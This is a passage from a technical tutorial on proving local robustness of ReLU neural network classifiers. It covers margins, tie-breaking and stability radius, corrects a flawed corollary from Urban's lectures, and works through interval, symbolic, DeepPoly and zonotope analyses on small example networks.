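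- The third is g minus a penalty that grows as that coordinate falls below its value at x.

The penalties are steep enough to push the second output down to −1 or lower somewhere in the ball, and the third output somewhere else, so only the constant 0 can be the largest output throughout. If g is positive anywhere, at least one of the other outputs equals g there and exceeds the constant. The new network is therefore stable exactly when g is zero on the whole ball, meaning that no other class ever scores higher than j. This requires ties at 0 to be resolved in favour of the constant.

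### Margins and ties

Most proofs work with scores, not classes. If s_j(x′) is the score of class j at x′, the margin of class c is

m_c(x′) = s_c(x′) − max_{j ≠ c} s_j(x′).

A positive margin means that c scores higher than every other class, so showing that m_c is positive throughout P(x) proves stability for c. With ten classes, this means showing that nine score differences are positive. A ReLU network's scores are continuous, so the margin has a minimum on a closed L∞ ball, and the proof only has to show that this minimum is above zero.

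In the example network, the first hidden neuron stays at 0 for inputs near (1, 0), and the margin of class 0 simplifies to

m_0 = 0.9273 − 1.4519 · x11, where x11 = 1.88 − 1.25·x00 − 0.64·x01.

At (1, 0) the margin is 0.0126. On an L∞ ball of radius ε around this point, x11 can rise by at most (1.25 + 0.64)ε = 1.89ε, so the smallest margin is about 0.0126 − 2.744ε. For ε = 0.004 the smallest margin is 0.0016, which proves that the network is stable on that ball. For ε = 0.005 it is −0.0011, and the network assigns class 1 to the corner (0.995, −0.005).

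The size of a margin is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores. Doubling all the weights and biases in the last layer doubles every margin but doesn't change any prediction.

When the margin is exactly zero, c ties with another class, and whether stability holds depends on how the definition treats ties. Urban's program returns class 0 only if x31 < x30, so ties go to class 1. Wurm's encoding of classification robustness requires only that no score exceed the score of class j, so either tied class can satisfy it. In Wurm's example, a function of one input has two scores that both equal ½ between −½ and ½. It meets the condition for both classes on the ball of radius ½ around 0, so c is not unique.

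Boetius and Leue also accept ties in their formula for two outputs having the same class, so the scores (1, 0) and (1, 1) count as the same class, and so do (1, 1) and (0, 1), but (1, 0) and (0, 1) do not.

It is safest to prove that the margin is strictly positive, because this guarantees stability under any tie-breaking rule. Proving only that the margin is at least zero does not guarantee this, because the program may assign tied inputs to the other class. However, the strict test can fail for a stable network. If the two scores are equal for every input, Urban's program always returns class 1 and is therefore stable, but its margin is zero everywhere.

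### Wrong predictions, constant networks and decision boundaries

Own-class stability doesn't require correct predictions, and constant networks are an extreme case. Setting all the last-layer weights of the example network to zero and keeping the biases gives scores of 0.45 and −0.45 for every input. The network then always predicts class 0 with a margin of 0.9, so it is stable at every input for every ε but useless as a classifier. Comparing networks by stability therefore requires looking at their accuracy too.

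Inputs on a decision boundary cause the opposite difficulty. In the example network, the two scores are equal at about (0.993, 0), and the tie-breaking rule assigns this input to class 1. Any increase in its first value changes the prediction to class 0, so the network is stable there only for ε = 0, when P(x) contains only x.

Athavale and colleagues note that there are always inputs arbitrarily close to the decision boundary, and that these violate local robustness. Such a violation does not make a network defective. One remedy they describe is to assign an extra class to inputs whose two highest probabilities are too close together, and to apply a weaker requirement to these inputs, since they have no clear prediction to preserve.

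A common alternative is to use the true label y as the fixed class. Since x lies in P(x), M is fixed-class stable for y exactly when it classifies x correctly and is own-class stable at x. This choice excludes predictions that are stable but wrong. However, a failure could mean that M misclassifies x or that it is unstable there.

The two versions can give different totals for the same network. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly and is own-class stable at 80 of those 90 and at 6 of the 10 it misclassifies. It is then own-class stable at 86 images but fixed-class stable for the true label at only 80. The 87% figure for the MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues tested is a fixed-class total, because it counts images whose prediction provably stays at the correct class.

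When a deployed network receives a new image, the true label y is unknown. Own-class stability is then the only one of the two properties that a verifier can check, because it uses the network's own prediction as c.

### The stability radius

If M is stable at x for some ε, it is also stable there for every smaller ε, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one, where all inputs have the same class as x. A counterexample at distance r from x rules out stability for every ε of r or more.

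The values of ε for which M is stable at x therefore form an unbroken range that starts at 0. The upper end of this range is the *stability radius* (formally, the supremum of these values), which is infinite for a constant network. A proof of stability gives a lower bound on the radius, and a counterexample gives an upper bound. For the example network at (1, 0), the proof for ε = 0.004 and the counterexample (0.99, 0) place the L∞ radius between 0.004 and 0.01. The margin formula gives the exact values for three distances:

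| Distance | Stability radius at (1, 0) |
|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.00459 |
| L2 | 0.00618 |
| L1 | 0.00694 |

These figures assume that inputs can be any real numbers. Whether the network is stable at the radius itself depends on the tie-breaking rule. At (1, 0), the ball with exactly the L∞ radius has a corner where the scores tie. The program assigns that corner to class 1, so the network is not stable on this ball, although it is stable on every smaller one. At (0.99, 0), where the prediction is class 1 and the L∞ radius is 0.00202, the program also assigns the tied corner to class 1, so the network is stable on the ball with exactly that radius.

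Stability at x also gives some protection to nearby inputs. Suppose M is stable at x with radius ε, and x′ is at a distance d = δ(x, x′) of no more than ε. Let z be any input within ε − d of x′. By the triangle inequality,

δ(x, z) ≤ δ(x, x′) + δ(x′, z) ≤ d + (ε − d) = ε.

So z and x′ both lie in the ball around x, and M gives them the same class as x. M is therefore stable at x′ with radius ε − d. The argument works for all four distances from the previous section, since each obeys the triangle inequality.

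In the example network, an input at an L∞ distance of 0.002 from (1, 0) has a guaranteed radius of 0.00259. The true radius equals this guarantee at (0.998, −0.002), which lies in the direction where the margin falls fastest, and is 0.00327 at (0.998, 0). The argument also works with x and x′ exchanged, so the radii at two inputs can't differ by more than the distance between them, even if the inputs belong to different classes.

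When a network receives an input that is close to a test image but not identical to it, the stability proof for the test image guarantees a smaller radius around that input. With ε = 8/255, the guaranteed radius is 3/255 for an input 5/255 away from the test image and zero for an input at the edge of the ball.

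## From stable behaviours to a stable network

Verifiers analyse behaviours, but the result people want is about a network. To connect the two, let S be the set containing the semantics of every network that is own-class stable at x for a given ε. In July 2024, Urban stated the connection as a theorem, which she repeated in January 2025:

M is stable at x if and only if {⟦M⟧} ⊆ S.

The theorem applies the general rule from the first section, that M has a property P exactly when {⟦M⟧} ⊆ P, to the property S. It uses no fact about neural networks, so it only restates the definition of stability. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) states a theorem of the same form for a fairness property, with a one-sentence proof that begins "The proof follows trivially".

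### What the restatement gains

When properties are sets, one property implies another exactly when the first is a subset of the second. Urban and colleagues call {⟦M⟧} the strongest property of M because it implies every other property that M has. Intersection corresponds to "and". For example, a network is stable at each of 100 test images exactly when its semantics lies in the intersection of 100 sets, one for each image.

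A proof can also use an intermediate property Q, since {⟦M⟧} ⊆ Q and Q ⊆ S together imply {⟦M⟧} ⊆ S. For example, Q can be the set of semantics of all networks whose last-layer weights are zero. Each of these networks computes the same scores for every input, so Q ⊆ S for every x and every ε. If M's last-layer weights are all zero, we can therefore conclude that M is stable without computing any of its behaviours.

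Most networks have no such feature, so a verifier has to analyse what they compute. But S is a set of sets of behaviours, which is awkward to compute with. Comparing ⟦M⟧ directly with one large set of acceptable behaviours would be simpler.

### A corollary that fails

The July 2024 and January 2025 lectures offer such a comparison as a corollary of the theorem:

M is stable at x if and only if ⟦M⟧ ⊆ ⋃S.

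The union ⋃S contains every behaviour that occurs in at least one stable network. Half of the corollary is correct because, if M is stable, ⟦M⟧ is one of the sets that make up the union and is therefore a subset of it. The other half is false, as the following counterexample shows. The counterexample is not from the lectures, which don't discuss this.

Suppose the input is a single number z, with x = 0 and ε = 1, so that P(x) is the interval from −1 to 1. Let M predict class A for every z up to 0.5 and class B for every larger z. M is unstable at 0, because it assigns A to 0 and B to 1. A network that always predicts A is stable, and so is one that always predicts B. If we record only the input and the class of each run, every run of M with z ≤ 0.5 is also a run of the first constant network, and every other run of M is a run of the second. All of M's behaviours therefore lie in ⋃S, although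 M is not stable.

Full behaviours also include the neuron values, so the constant networks have to match those too. Suppose M has one hidden neuron, h = max(0, z). A always scores 0.5, B scores h, and ties go to A. The table compares M with two networks of the same shape, with zero weights and biases equal to M's neuron values at z = 0 and z = 1 respectively.

| Network | h | Score of A | Score of B | Prediction at 0 | Prediction at 1 | Stable at 0 |
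|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | max(0, z) | 0.5 | h | A | B | no |
| K₀ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A | A | yes |
| K₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | B | B | yes |

M's run from 0 is identical to K₀'s run from 0, and its run from 1 is identical to K₁'s run from 1. Matching M's other runs requires further constant networks, one for each combination of neuron values. If the record also includes each ReLU's input sum, the bias has to equal that sum, and the ReLU then produces the right value by itself.

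The previous section used the same construction to show that own-class stability is not a trace property. The construction works for every run of every ReLU network, so ⋃S contains every behaviour of every such network. The test ⟦M⟧ ⊆ ⋃S therefore never fails, and a verifier that used it would classify every network as stable.

In both lectures, the theorem meant to justify approximate analysis uses the same union. According to the theorem, M is stable if some over-approximation of ⟦M⟧ lies inside ⋃S. This is false for the same reason, since ⟦M⟧ is an over-approximation of itself. The error does not affect the method taught in the lectures, because Urban tells the analyst to check whether the computed output lies within the "expected output", which in the worked example is a single class.

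### Why the union loses information

A union keeps the behaviours but discards the information about which of them occur together in one network. *Calculational Design of [In]Correctness Transformational Program Logics by Abstract Interpretation* (2023) gives the general rule for moving between the two levels. For any set P of sets of behaviours and any set B of behaviours,

⋃P ⊆ B if and only if P ⊆ ℘(B),

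where ℘(B) is the set of all subsets of B. With P = {⟦M⟧} and B = ⋃S, the rule shows that ⟦M⟧ ⊆ ⋃S is equivalent to {⟦M⟧} ⊆ ℘(⋃S). The corollary has thus replaced S by ℘(⋃S), which contains every set that one can assemble from the behaviours of stable networks. For a trace property the replacement does no harm, because any network assembled from allowed behaviours is itself allowed.

A_A is the set of behaviours that end in A if they start in P(x), and A_B is the corresponding set for B. With two classes, the semantics of a stable network is a subset of A_A or of A_B, so it is a member of ℘(A_A) or ℘(A_B). The semantics of the example network M is a member of neither power set, but it is a member of ℘(A_A ∪ A_B), because each of its behaviours is in A_A or A_B.

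An analysis can avoid this loss by approximating sets of sets of behaviours without merging them. *Hypercollecting Semantics and its Application to Static Analysis of Information Flow* (2016) develops this approach for security policies. A simpler solution works for local stability.

### Fixing the class first

Let c be the class that M predicts at x, and let S_c contain the semantics of only those stable networks that predict c at x. Every run of these networks from P(x) ends in c, so every run from P(x) in the union ⋃S_c does too. If ⟦M⟧ ⊆ ⋃S_c, then M gives class c to all of P(x) and is stable, so the corollary is correct for S_c. In the example, c is A, so K₁ no longer contributes to the union and M's run from 1 falls outside it.

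The previous section gave a more direct condition, ⟦M⟧ ⊆ A_c, which is equivalent to stability for a deterministic network that predicts c at x. Only some of M's behaviours need checking, because those that start outside P(x) belong to A_c automatically. Writing ⟦M⟧_P for the behaviours of M that start in P(x), we get

⟦M⟧ ⊆ A_c if and only if ⟦M⟧_P ⊆ A_c.

By the theorem in Urban's summer 2025 lectures, M is stable if and only if the set of allowed behaviours includes all of M's behaviours, or equivalently, all those that start in P(x). The union no longer appears, without explanation in the slides. The theorem holds for own-class stability if C(x) is the class that M itself predicts.

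Urban denotes the behaviours from P(x) by her symbol for prefix traces, which may stop before the end of a run. A trace that stops at a hidden layer has no predicted class, so the theorem makes sense only for completed runs.

### Proof by over-approximation

The soundness theorem concerns a set T that over-approximates ⟦M⟧_P:

If ⟦M⟧_P ⊆ T and T ⊆ A_c, then M is stable at x.

To prove this, take any input x′ in P(x). The run of M from x′ is in ⟦M⟧_P, hence in T, and hence in A_c. Since the run is in A_c and starts in P(x), it ends in class c. So M assigns c to every input in P(x), including x.

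In Urban's version of the theorem, T may contain impossible behaviours because the analysis can start from a set larger than P(x), such as the box around an L2 ball, and can also over-approximate the computation. The argument still holds because T contains every real behaviour from P(x).

As with Wurm's class-by-class tests, the verifier doesn't need c in advance, because if T lies inside A_c for some class c, that class must be the prediction at x.

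In general, showing that a larger set of behaviours satisfies a hyperproperty does not prove that the program satisfies it. Cousot and Wang (2024), in *Calculational Design of Hyperlogics by Abstract Interpretation*, explain that a program satisfies a hyperproperty only if its exact semantics is a member of it. A general proof method must therefore describe the semantics exactly, which they call an extreme requirement. They then study restricted kinds of hyperproperty with simpler proof rules.

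The fairness property that Urban and colleagues studied, for example, requires that every outcome remain possible whatever value a sensitive input, such as age, takes. If a set contains two runs in which a younger and an older applicant ask for the same amount of credit and both get it, the set meets this requirement. If we remove the older applicant's run, the smaller set fails, because the younger applicant's run no longer has a counterpart. A set that is fair by this definition can therefore have unfair subsets, so finding a fair set that contains ⟦M⟧ does not by itself show that M is fair. Urban and colleagues instead check that inputs leading to different outcomes always differ in something other than the sensitive features. Over-approximation can make this check fail wrongly, but can't make it succeed wrongly.

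Stability doesn't have this problem because Urban's July 2024 formula only requires that certain pairs of runs agree, and removing runs can't create a disagreement. If a set of runs meets the condition, so do all its subsets. Hyperproperties with this feature are called *down-closed*, and *The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation* (2026) notes that researchers study them widely because they support approximation.

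Applying the July 2024 formula to T therefore also gives a sound test, and it is the same one. T contains M's run from x, which ends in c, so the formula requires every run in T from P(x) to end in c, which is the condition T ⊆ A_c.

### What an alarm means

The converse of the soundness theorem is false, because T may contain impossible behaviours outside A_c even when M is stable. The analysis then raises a false alarm.

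A network with one input z and two hidden neurons shows the possible cases. Let x = 0 and ε = 1 again, and let

- h₁ = max(0, z) and h₂ = max(0, −z),
- the score of B be h₁ + h₂,
- the score of A be a constant k.

At most one of the hidden neurons is positive at a time, so the score of B is the absolute value of z and never exceeds 1 on P(x). An analysis that bounds each neuron separately gives a range of 0 to 1 for both h₁ and h₂, and therefore a range of 0 to 2 for their sum, which includes the impossible case in which both equal 1. This analysis can prove stability for class A only if k is greater than 2.

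| Score k of class A | Real predictions on P(x) | Result of the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | always A | proof of stability |
| 1.5 | always A | alarm (false) |
| 0.5 | B where z is below −0.5 or above 0.5 | alarm (justified) |

The analysis computes the same range for the score of B in all three cases, and its result doesn't distinguish the false alarm from the justified one. Confirming an alarm requires finding an input that the network assigns to class B. For k = 0.5, z = 1 is such an input. For k = 1.5, no such input exists, but testing alone can't show that.

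An alarm also doesn't measure how unstable a network is or determine whether it is stable at smaller radii. For k = 1.5 and ε = 0.7, the same analysis bounds the score of B by 1.4 and proves the network stable. The network is stable at both ε = 0.7 and ε = 1, but the proof at the first radius and the alarm at the second are both correct results of a sound method.

Dividing P(x) into parts can remove a false alarm. For z from −1 to 0, h₁ is 0, so the score of B is at most 1. The same bound holds for z from 0 to 1, because h₂ is 0 there. If k = 1.5, both parts therefore have class A throughout, and so does the whole interval.

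The network must predict the same class in every part. In the earlier counterexample, M predicts A from −1 to 0.5 and B from there to 1. An analysis that checked only whether predictions agree within each part would wrongly classify M as stable, repeating the mistake in the corollary. Urban and colleagues take a similar precaution in their fairness analysis. In their example, a network approves or refuses credit based on the amount requested and the applicant's age. They divide the range of amounts but never the range of ages, so applicants who differ only in age, whose outcomes must be compared, stay in the same part.

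An over-approximation can sometimes prove instability too. For k = 0.5 and inputs from 0.6 to 1, the analysis puts the score of B between 0.6 and 1, above the score of A. All these inputs therefore have class B, while x = 0 has class A. The same argument works for any non-empty part of P(x) whose whole over-approximation lies in a class other than c.

### From one layer to the next

A network is a sequence of layers, so a verifier can build its over-approximation one layer at a time. Let f_i be the function that computes the values of layer i from those of layer i − 1, and let layer N be the last. The verifier starts from a set E₀ that contains P(x). For each layer in turn, it then finds a sound enclosure of the layer's values, which is a set E_i that contains f_i(v) for every v in E_{i−1}.

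The enclosures of single layers combine into an enclosure of the whole network. Any x′ in P(x) lies in E₀, so the values it produces in layer 1 lie in E₁, those in layer 2 lie in E₂, and so on up to the scores, which lie in E_N. If class c has the highest score at every point of E_N, then M predicts c at x′. In terms of the soundness theorem, T is the set of all sequences that start in E₀, pass through E₁ to E_N in order, and end in the class with the highest score. Many of these sequences don't satisfy the network's equations, but they include every real run from P(x).

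In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) describe abstract interpretation of networks as enclosing values and following the enclosures through the layers. They list boxes, zonotopes (a family of symmetrical shapes with flat faces) and general polytopes as possible enclosures, in order of increasing accuracy and decreasing efficiency. An analysis may change shapes between layers, as long as the new shape contains the old one.

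This structure makes soundness easier to establish. Developers can prove one rule sound for weighted sums and another for ReLUs, and the two rules cover ReLU networks of any depth. But a mistake in a single rule can invalidate the result. Suppose a layer computes the absolute value of z, and a faulty rule evaluates it only at the ends of the interval from −1 to 1. Both ends give 1, so the rule returns only 1 and misses the values from 0 up to 1. If the layer's output is B's score and A's score is 0.5, the verifier would wrongly certify that the network always predicts B, although the network predicts A at z = 0.

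If the bounds for each layer are sound, so is the bound for the network, but it may be loose even when each layer's bounds are as tight as possible. In the two-neuron example, the smallest box containing the hidden values is the square where h₁ and h₂ each range from 0 to 1, and the smallest interval for their sum on that square is 0 to 2. The upper bound of 2 is twice the true maximum because the square includes points where both neurons are positive, whereas at least one of them is 0 for every input.

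An analysis can also work backwards through the layers. Urban and colleagues start from each class and compute an over-approximation of the inputs that lead to it. This method can prove stability, because M must assign c to all of P(x) if none of the sets for the other classes overlaps P(x). If some of them do, the network may or may not be stable, but M still assigns c to every input in P(x) that lies outside those sets.

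### Hidden layers need not be stable

The only condition on classes applies to E_N, the enclosure of the scores, so the values in the hidden layers may vary by any amount. In the two-neuron network with k = 3, the prediction is A throughout, even though the hidden values move from (0, 1) at z = −1 to (1, 0) at z = 1 and both neurons switch between zero and a positive value.

How far hidden values move isn't a meaningful measure of stability without the weights of the layers that follow. Multiplying the weights and biases of a hidden ReLU layer by 1,000 makes its values vary 1,000 times as much. Dividing the next layer's weights by 1,000 cancels the effect, so every prediction and the stability radius stay the same.

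The prediction can also change when a hidden layer changes only slightly. In the seven-line network from the first section, moving the input from (1, 0) to (0.99, 0) changes only one value in the first hidden layer, by 0.0125, and this reverses the prediction.

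## A stability proof worked through in numbers

In her lectures, Urban applies the layer-by-layer method from the previous section to a small network, using several abstract domains. The network has two inputs, x0 and x1, and computes three pairs of values:

- a = x0 + x1 + 4 and b = 0.5·x0 + 0.5·x1 + 3
- p = 2a + 3b and q = a − b
- u = p − q − 14 and v = 0.5p − 1.5q − 8

A ReLU follows each of a, b, p and q. The last two values, u and v, are the scores of class 0 and class 1. The input x is (0.5, 0.75), and P(x) is the unit square, as in the earlier example of clipping.

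At x, a is 5.25 and b is 3.625, so p is 21.375 and q is 1.625. All four are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The scores are u = 5.75 and v = 0.25, so the network predicts class 0, and stability means that u is greater than v on the whole square. (The summer 2025 slides mistakenly give a as 4.25 and so print the scores as 4.75 and 0.75, but the prediction is the same.)

### Intervals

An interval analysis finds the smallest value of a weighted sum by using the lower bound of every neuron with a positive weight and the upper bound of every neuron with a negative weight. For example, the smallest value of q = a − b is the lower bound of a minus the upper bound of b.

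| Value | Interval analysis | True range on the square |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 |
| b | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 |
| p | 17 to 24 | 17 to 24 |
| q | 0 to 3 | 1 to 2 |
| u | 0 to 10 | 2 to 8 |
| v | −4 to 4 | −1 to 1 |

The computed ranges for u and v overlap, so the analysis raises an alarm. The alarm is false because u is never below 2 and v is never above 1.

The first error occurs at q. Its lower bound of 0 combines a = 4 with b = 4, but a is 4 only at the corner (0, 0) and b is 4 only at (1, 1). Both increase with the sum s = x0 + x1, since a = s + 4 and b = 0.5s + 3, but the analysis keeps only a separate interval for each and so treats them as independent. This doesn't affect the bounds on p, because p adds a and b with positive weights and so reaches its extremes at the same corners as they do.

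The same thing happens one layer later, because p and q also rise together and both scores subtract a multiple of q. Even if we corrected the range of q to its true value, 1 to 2, before computing the scores, the computed ranges of u and v would still overlap, at 1 to 9 and −2.5 to 2.5. Urban and Miné warn that such losses can accumulate, and that an interval analysis may fail to prove a property even when intervals could express it. That is the case here, since the true ranges of u and v are intervals that don't overlap.

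### Expressions in the inputs

One remedy is to store a formula for each neuron as well as its range. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) adds such formulas to abstract interpretation to get tighter bounds. (Urban's slides cite this work as Li et al.) In the lecture's version, each neuron has a linear expression in the inputs and, where necessary, in earlier ReLU outputs. The analysis substitutes these expressions into the next layer, simplifies the result, and only then computes a range.

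For q this gives (x0 + x1 + 4) − (0.5·x0 + 0.5·x1 + 3) = 0.5·x0 + 0.5·x1 + 1, which lies between 1 and 2. The scores become

u = 3·x0 + 3·x1 + 2, between 2 and 8, and

v = x0 + x1 − 1, between −1 and 1.

The ranges no longer overlap, so the network is stable on the square. These ranges are exact because every hidden neuron stays positive on P(x), which makes the network linear there.

The unit square is also the whole valid input range, so the proof shows that the network never predicts class 1 for a valid input. The network would be useless as a classifier, but it illustrates the method. If the inputs could be any real numbers, the scores would tie where x0 + x1 = −1.5, and the L∞ stability radius at x would be 1.375.

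### A neuron that may switch off

The symbolic method has three rules for a ReLU. If the neuron's range has no negative values, the expression stays as it is. If the range has no positive values, the output is 0. If the range includes both, the ReLU isn't linear on P(x), so the analysis replaces its output with a new variable and records only that variable's range.

To show the effect of the third rule, Urban adds another layer. The values u and v now pass through ReLUs, and the new scores are w for class 0 and r for class 1:

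w = 0.5u − 2r + 1, where r = ReLU(v).

The value u is always positive, so its ReLU changes nothing, but v ranges from −1 to 1. The analysis therefore treats r as a new variable between 0 and 1. Substituting the expression for u gives

w = 1.5·x0 + 1.5·x1 + 2 − 2r,

which lies between 0 and 5 if r can take any value from 0 to 1. This overlaps with the range of r itself, so there is an alarm. (The January 2025 slides have + 1 in place of + 2 and a range of −1 to 4, which the summer slides correct.)

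This alarm is also false. The lower bound of 0 requires x0 = x1 = 0 and r = 1, but at (0, 0) v is −1 and r is 0. In terms of s, w equals 1.5s + 2 − 2·max(0, s − 1), which rises from 2 at s = 0 to 3.5 at s = 1 and then falls to 3 at s = 2. Its true range is 2 to 3.5, well above 1, the largest value of r. At x itself, w is 3.375 and r is 0.25.

Introducing the new variable removed the link between r and the inputs. A proof requires restoring part of that link in linear form.

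### Two lines around a ReLU

DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, introduced, keeps part of the link. It stores a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound for each neuron, along with a numerical range. Suppose a ReLU's input v ranges from L to H, with L negative and H positive. The upper bound on its output is the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph,

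ReLU(v) ≤ H·(v − L)/(H − L).

At v = L the line gives 0, and at v = H it gives H. In between, it lies above the graph because the graph bends upwards at 0. In the lecture network, L = −1 and H = 1, so r ≤ 0.5v + 0.5.

For the lower bound, any line λv with λ between 0 and 1 is sound. When v is negative, λv is at most 0, which is the ReLU's output. When v is positive, λv is at most v, which is again the output. DeepPoly considers only λ = 0 and λ = 1, and chooses whichever leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper lines:

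- With the lower line 0, the area is H(H − L)/2.
- With the lower line v, the area is −L(H − L)/2.

The choice thus depends on which side of zero the range extends further. If H is greater than −L, DeepPoly uses v. Otherwise, including when the two are equal, it uses 0. In the lecture network both areas are 1, so the lower line is 0 and we have

0 ≤ r ≤ 0.5v + 0.5.

When DeepPoly chooses the line v, it also lowers the stored numerical bound to L, even though a ReLU's output is never negative. Singh and colleagues explain that later steps rely on the numerical range containing every value the two lines allow.

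### Substituting back

We now have linear bounds for every neuron and want the smallest possible value of w. Since r has the weight −2 in w, the smallest value of w requires the largest value of r, so we substitute the upper line:

w ≥ 0.5u − 2(0.5v + 0.5) + 1 = 0.5u − v.

Next we replace u and v by their definitions:

w ≥ 0.5(p − q − 14) − (0.5p − 1.5q − 8) = q + 1.

The terms in p cancel. Replacing q by a − b, and then a and b by their expressions in the inputs, gives

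w ≥ a − b + 1 = 0.5·x0 + 0.5·x1 + 2 ≥ 2.

To bound w from above, we use the lower line r ≥ 0, which gives w ≤ 0.5u + 1. The same substitutions then give w ≤ 1.5·x0 + 1.5·x1 + 2 ≤ 5. DeepPoly therefore computes that w lies between 2 and 5 and r between 0 and 1, which proves stability.

This procedure, called back-substitution, works because it delays replacing neurons with their numerical ranges, which discards any relation between them. The table shows the range of w we would get by stopping at each layer and inserting the numerical bounds found there.

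| Stop at | Lower bound on w | Upper bound on w | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| u and r | 0.5u − 2r + 1 | 0.5u − 2r + 1 | 0 to 5 |
| p and q | q + 1 | 0.5p − 0.5q − 6 | 2 to 5.5 |
| a and b | a − b + 1 | 0.5a + 2b − 6 | 1 to 5 |
| x0 and x1 | 0.5·x0 + 0.5·x1 + 2 | 1.5·x0 + 1.5·x1 + 2 | 2 to 5 |

Going back further doesn't always tighten the range. The lower bound is 2 at p and q, because only q remains and its range is exact. One layer earlier, the bound drops to 1 because a and b are again treated as independent, and a bound of 1 would no longer exclude a tie with r. The bounds in every row are sound, so an analyst can stop at any layer that gives a strong enough one. Singh and colleagues describe stopping early as a way to trade precision for speed.

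The upper bound of 5 is well above the true maximum of 3.5. The other lower line, r ≥ v, would give w ≤ 4 − 0.5·x0 − 0.5·x1, which is at most 4. Using both lines would give the exact maximum, because the two upper bounds on w cross at x0 + x1 = 1, where both equal 3.5.

DeepPoly keeps only one of the two lower lines because the number of combinations would otherwise grow too fast. A sum of n such ReLUs with positive weights would have 2^n possible lower bounds, which is more than 10^15 for 50 ReLUs. Keeping one lower and one upper bound per neuron avoids this growth but gives a looser bound, which doesn't matter in this example.

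DeepPoly also removes the false alarm from the two-neuron example in the previous section, where h₁ = max(0, z), h₂ = max(0, −z) and z runs from −1 to 1. It bounds h₁ above by the line 0.5z + 0.5 and h₂ by −0.5z + 0.5. These bounds add up to 1, the true maximum of h₁ + h₂, so the interval doesn't need to be split.

### Comparing the scores directly

So far, a proof has required that the ranges of the two scores don't overlap. This is stricter than necessary, because the scores can both be high at one input and both low at another. Singh and colleagues instead add a neuron for the margin (the difference between the scores) and compute a lower bound for it.

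In the extended lecture network, the difference is w − r = 0.5u − 3r + 1. Substituting r ≤ 0.5v + 0.5 and rewriting the result in terms of the inputs makes all the x0 and x1 terms cancel, leaving w − r ≥ 2, which is the true minimum margin. Comparing the ranges of w and r guarantees a margin of only 2 − 1 = 1.

Interval analysis can also prove stability for the original network if it bounds the difference u − v directly. The difference simplifies to 0.5p + 0.5q − 6, and the hidden-layer intervals give p ≥ 17 and q ≥ 0, so it is at least 2.5. The false alarm came from computing separate ranges for u and v. Bounding the difference directly doesn't help in the extended network, where the lower bound for w − r is −11 with intervals and −1 with the symbolic method, so both still raise an alarm.

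Singh and colleagues' own example shows how much can cancel. For inputs between −1 and 1, let

- c = ReLU(x0 + x1) and d = ReLU(x0 − x1),
- e = c + d and f = ReLU(c − d),
- the scores be e + f + 1 and f.

DeepPoly puts the first score between 1 and 5.5 and the second between 0 and 2, so the ranges overlap. But f cancels when the second score is subtracted from the first, leaving e + 1, which back-substitution places between 1 and 4. The true range of this difference is 1 to 3.

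The cancellation is possible only while the formulas still contain f. Urban compares this with a variant that immediately rewrites each neuron's bounds in terms of the inputs. When the variant computes the difference, it already has separate input expressions for the two scores, and it combines the lower bound of one with the upper bound of the other. The resulting range is −1 to 6, which doesn't prove stability.

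### A smaller region with a looser bound

The symbolic method's bounds can be tighter than DeepPoly's. In a later example, Urban restricts x0 to the range 0 to 1 and subtracts 1.25 from the second score. DeepPoly then puts the first score at 1 or more and the second at up to 13/12, or about 1.083, so the ranges overlap slightly. The symbolic method puts the second score at no more than 0.75, which proves stability.

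The difference comes from the choice of lower line. Because x0 − x1 ranges from −1 to 2, the area rule selects x0 − x1 as the lower bound for d, and this line falls to −1 although d is never negative. This raises the upper bound on c − d to 7/3, whereas the symbolic method, which keeps c and d between 0 and 2, gives 2.

DeepPoly gives a tighter bound on the region where x0 runs from −1 to 1, even though that region is twice as large. Both ranges are then symmetric, so the area rule selects 0 and the upper bound on the second score is 0.75. Choosing the smallest area is therefore only a rule of thumb, because it ignores how later layers use the neuron.

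Urban runs both methods and keeps the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound for each neuron. In abstract interpretation, a combination like this, in which the domains exchange information, is called a reduced product. It brings the second score's upper bound back to 0.75. Plain intervals are also enough to prove this case if one compares the scores directly, because their difference is e + 2.25 and e is never negative.

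### Zonotopes and AI2

AI2, the earliest of these systems, already had an option between plain intervals and general polyhedra. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *AI2*, used zonotopes, which describe every neuron with a shared set of error terms. Each error term is an unknown number in a fixed range, usually −1 to 1. For the unit square, we can write x0 = 0.5 + 0.5e₀ and x1 = 0.5 + 0.5e₁. The first two hidden neurons of the lecture network are then

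a = 5 + 0.5e₀ + 0.5e₁ and b = 3.5 + 0.25e₀ + 0.25e₁.

Since both use the same error terms, subtracting them gives q = 1.5 + 0.25e₀ + 0.25e₁, with the correct range of 1 to 2. Zonotopes handle every weighted sum exactly, so they also prove the original lecture network stable. An L∞ ball is a zonotope with one error term for each input.

Gehr and colleagues compare three shapes on the points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). They aim to prove that 2x − y is never below −2, where x and y are the first and second coordinates.

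| Enclosure | Points with whole-number coordinates | Range of the expression |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 9 | −3 to 3 |
| Zonotope | 7 | −2 to 2 |
| Polyhedron | 5 | −1 to 2 |
| The four points alone | 4 | −1 to 2 |

The box is too loose to prove stability, but the zonotope and the polyhedron are both tight enough. The zonotope is looser than the polyhedron because it must be symmetric about its centre, and the four points are not.

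Applying a ReLU to a zonotope usually produces a shape that isn't a zonotope. AI2 splits the zonotope where the neuron's input is zero, sets the neuron to 0 in the negative part, and encloses both parts in a single new zonotope. In Gehr and colleagues' example, this enclosure still contains points where the neuron's output is as low as −1. They note that AI2 therefore can't prove that the output is non-negative, even though a ReLU's output always is. AI2 can still use the enclosure to prove that all four points get the same class.

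A more specialised rule avoids the splitting. DeepZ, a system that Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, uses zonotope approximations designed for neural networks. One can enclose an uncertain ReLU between two parallel lines by adding one new error term. For the lecture network this means

r = 0.5v + 0.25 + 0.25e₂,

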